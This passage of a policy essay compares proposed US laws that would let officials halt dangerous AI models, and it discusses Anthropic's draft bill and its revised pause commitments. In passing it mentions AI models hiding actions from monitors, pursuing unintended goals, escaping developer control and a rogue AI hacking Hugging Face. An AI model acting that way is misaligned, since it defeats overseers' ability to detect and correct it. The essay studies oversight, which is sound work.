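| Duty to order a halt | None | None |

The Kill Switch Act would mostly help officials who already have a visible reason to act. An incident counts if a model does something nobody intended and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It also counts if the model hides its actions from a monitoring system or pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, so an order could sometimes come before serious harm, but a warning like Amazon's wouldn't be enough. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so lawyers could argue over whether it covers a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which began in a test.

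Developers would have to report an incident within 15 days, which should raise b by making it harder for the Secretary to claim ignorance. But the Secretary has to report to Congress only after ordering something. A Secretary who read an incident report and did nothing would not have to explain that to anyone, and the bill exempts developers' nonpublic information from freedom-of-information requests. Because an order has no end date, C is larger and the Secretary also faces an awkward decision about when to lift it.

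The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raises the objection that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The bill does not protect the Secretary from pressure by the president or calls from a company. The courts and the requirement that an order be proportionate to the incident limit misuse.

The July FRONTIER Act is better designed for officials who fear blame. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as mainly a way to make developers' work visible, with "a big stick attached", which is the emergency order. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a final order could continue past 90 days only with a new finding, and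 the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met the stated conditions or the risk had passed. Both rules lower C. The bill would also give an official a clear power to stop training, which no current US law does.

The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary, so there would be a record of the warning if the Secretary refused to act. Congress would get reports twice a year on how the Secretary used the power, but the summary doesn't mention any duty to answer the verifier. Requiring a written reply to each warning would be an easy improvement.

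Verifiers may stay quiet for much the same reasons as a timid official. A verifier that raises a false alarm may lose its customer, while the bill protects a verifier that misses a catastrophe from nearly all lawsuits. The bill does ask the GAO to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

The July text also leaves the Commerce Secretary exposed to pressure from companies. A new Under Secretary for AI security would advise on orders, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint that person and could ignore the advice. A company would still need to persuade only the Secretary or the president. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and lets the Under Secretary raise that number but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer operations than that, the law would not cover them.

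If the July text had applied to the June halt, Commerce would have had to put its evidence against Anthropic in writing and defend it at a hearing. Commerce also could not have used an export letter to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, since the text would have been the only way for a federal official to do that. These rules would have discouraged an order based on a weak case. But Commerce could still have issued a provisional order lasting 45 days, which is longer than the 18 days the actual halt lasted.

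According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still gives the government power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, hasn't joined it, which makes it less likely to pass because it needs Republican votes in Congress.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

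Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a draft of the text on December 2. Because Maloy is a Republican, the bill is the only bipartisan proposal of the three that Hashim and colleagues compare. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

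Evaluators who see problems early make it harder for the Secretary to claim not to have known about them. But people who work beside a company's engineers every day may start to share their outlook. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to review its supervision of banks. He described staff who deferred to the banks and feared contradicting their own bosses. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce this risk, though they would have to learn a new company's systems each time.

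The draft would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to other people. This would affect the official indirectly, because a developer that would have to pay for a disaster gains more from a halt that prevents it. The developer should then fight the halt less hard, which should lower L.

Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted" at models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that this power would start almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. During that time, the Secretary could order halts but would lack most of the standards and test results needed to justify them. One of the later measures would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities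 grow, which could slow training without an emergency order.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require approval for advanced models, with independent verifiers doing the testing. In September, Schiff (2026) had supported putting independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Of the four proposals, the MONITOR Act would do the most to prevent missed halts before release, but it also carries the greatest risk of unneeded halts. Compared with the current informal approvals, a law could at least give developers criteria to meet and courts something to review. Officials would probably be slow to withdraw a model they had approved, as the FDA is with drugs.

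None of these proposals includes the central feature of prompt corrective action, a requirement that the regulator act. Under the two July texts, a cabinet member "may" act, and the SAFE draft likewise lets the Secretary block a release.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the results.

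In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The draft's harm levels are almost the same as those in the July FRONTIER Act, so they can't justify that criticism on their own. Anthropic says the draft reflects proposals it has promoted since June. Its interest in limiting halts is easy to understand after what happened to Fable 5 in June, but a clear standard could also protect developers from a halt ordered out of spite.

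### When a promise to stop becomes expensive

Companies can write triggers for themselves, as Anthropic did in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy matched levels of dangerous ability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more capable before the safeguards were ready. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe.

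In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy with a version that dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises regular public reports on risk and a list of safety goals. Time magazine reported that the company would delay development if its leaders thought it was ahead of its rivals and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

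Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also said that tests of dangerous abilities had produced less clear results than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company couldn't achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Chris Painter of the evaluator METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

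Kaplan's argument is reasonable up to a point, because a halt prevents little harm if a rival would soon cause it anyway. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. Competitors nearly always keep going, so a commitment that lapses when they do will nearly always lapse. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem that a sensible promise can later stop being in the promiser's interest to keep.

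Anthropic did keep some promises that required sacrifices. It applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, before it had established that the model needed them. It also delayed its next training run in November 2026, although the new policy gave its leaders more freedom not to. These sacrifices were far smaller than those an open-ended pause would have required.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups wanted binding government standards. A law would deal with Kaplan's objection inside the United States, since it would also apply to Anthropic's American rivals, but foreign developers could continue.

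Legislators also abandon triggers when the consequences become severe. In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which ordered automatic spending cuts if the federal deficit missed yearly targets. Congress loosened the targets in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990, when the law would have required enormous cuts. Prompt corrective action has survived since 1991, perhaps because it usually hurts one bank at a time, while the budget cuts threatened programs across the country at once. An AI trigger that suspended a single model would have a better chance of lasting than one that stopped all frontier training, because a full stop would lead every developer to ask Congress for relief at the same time.
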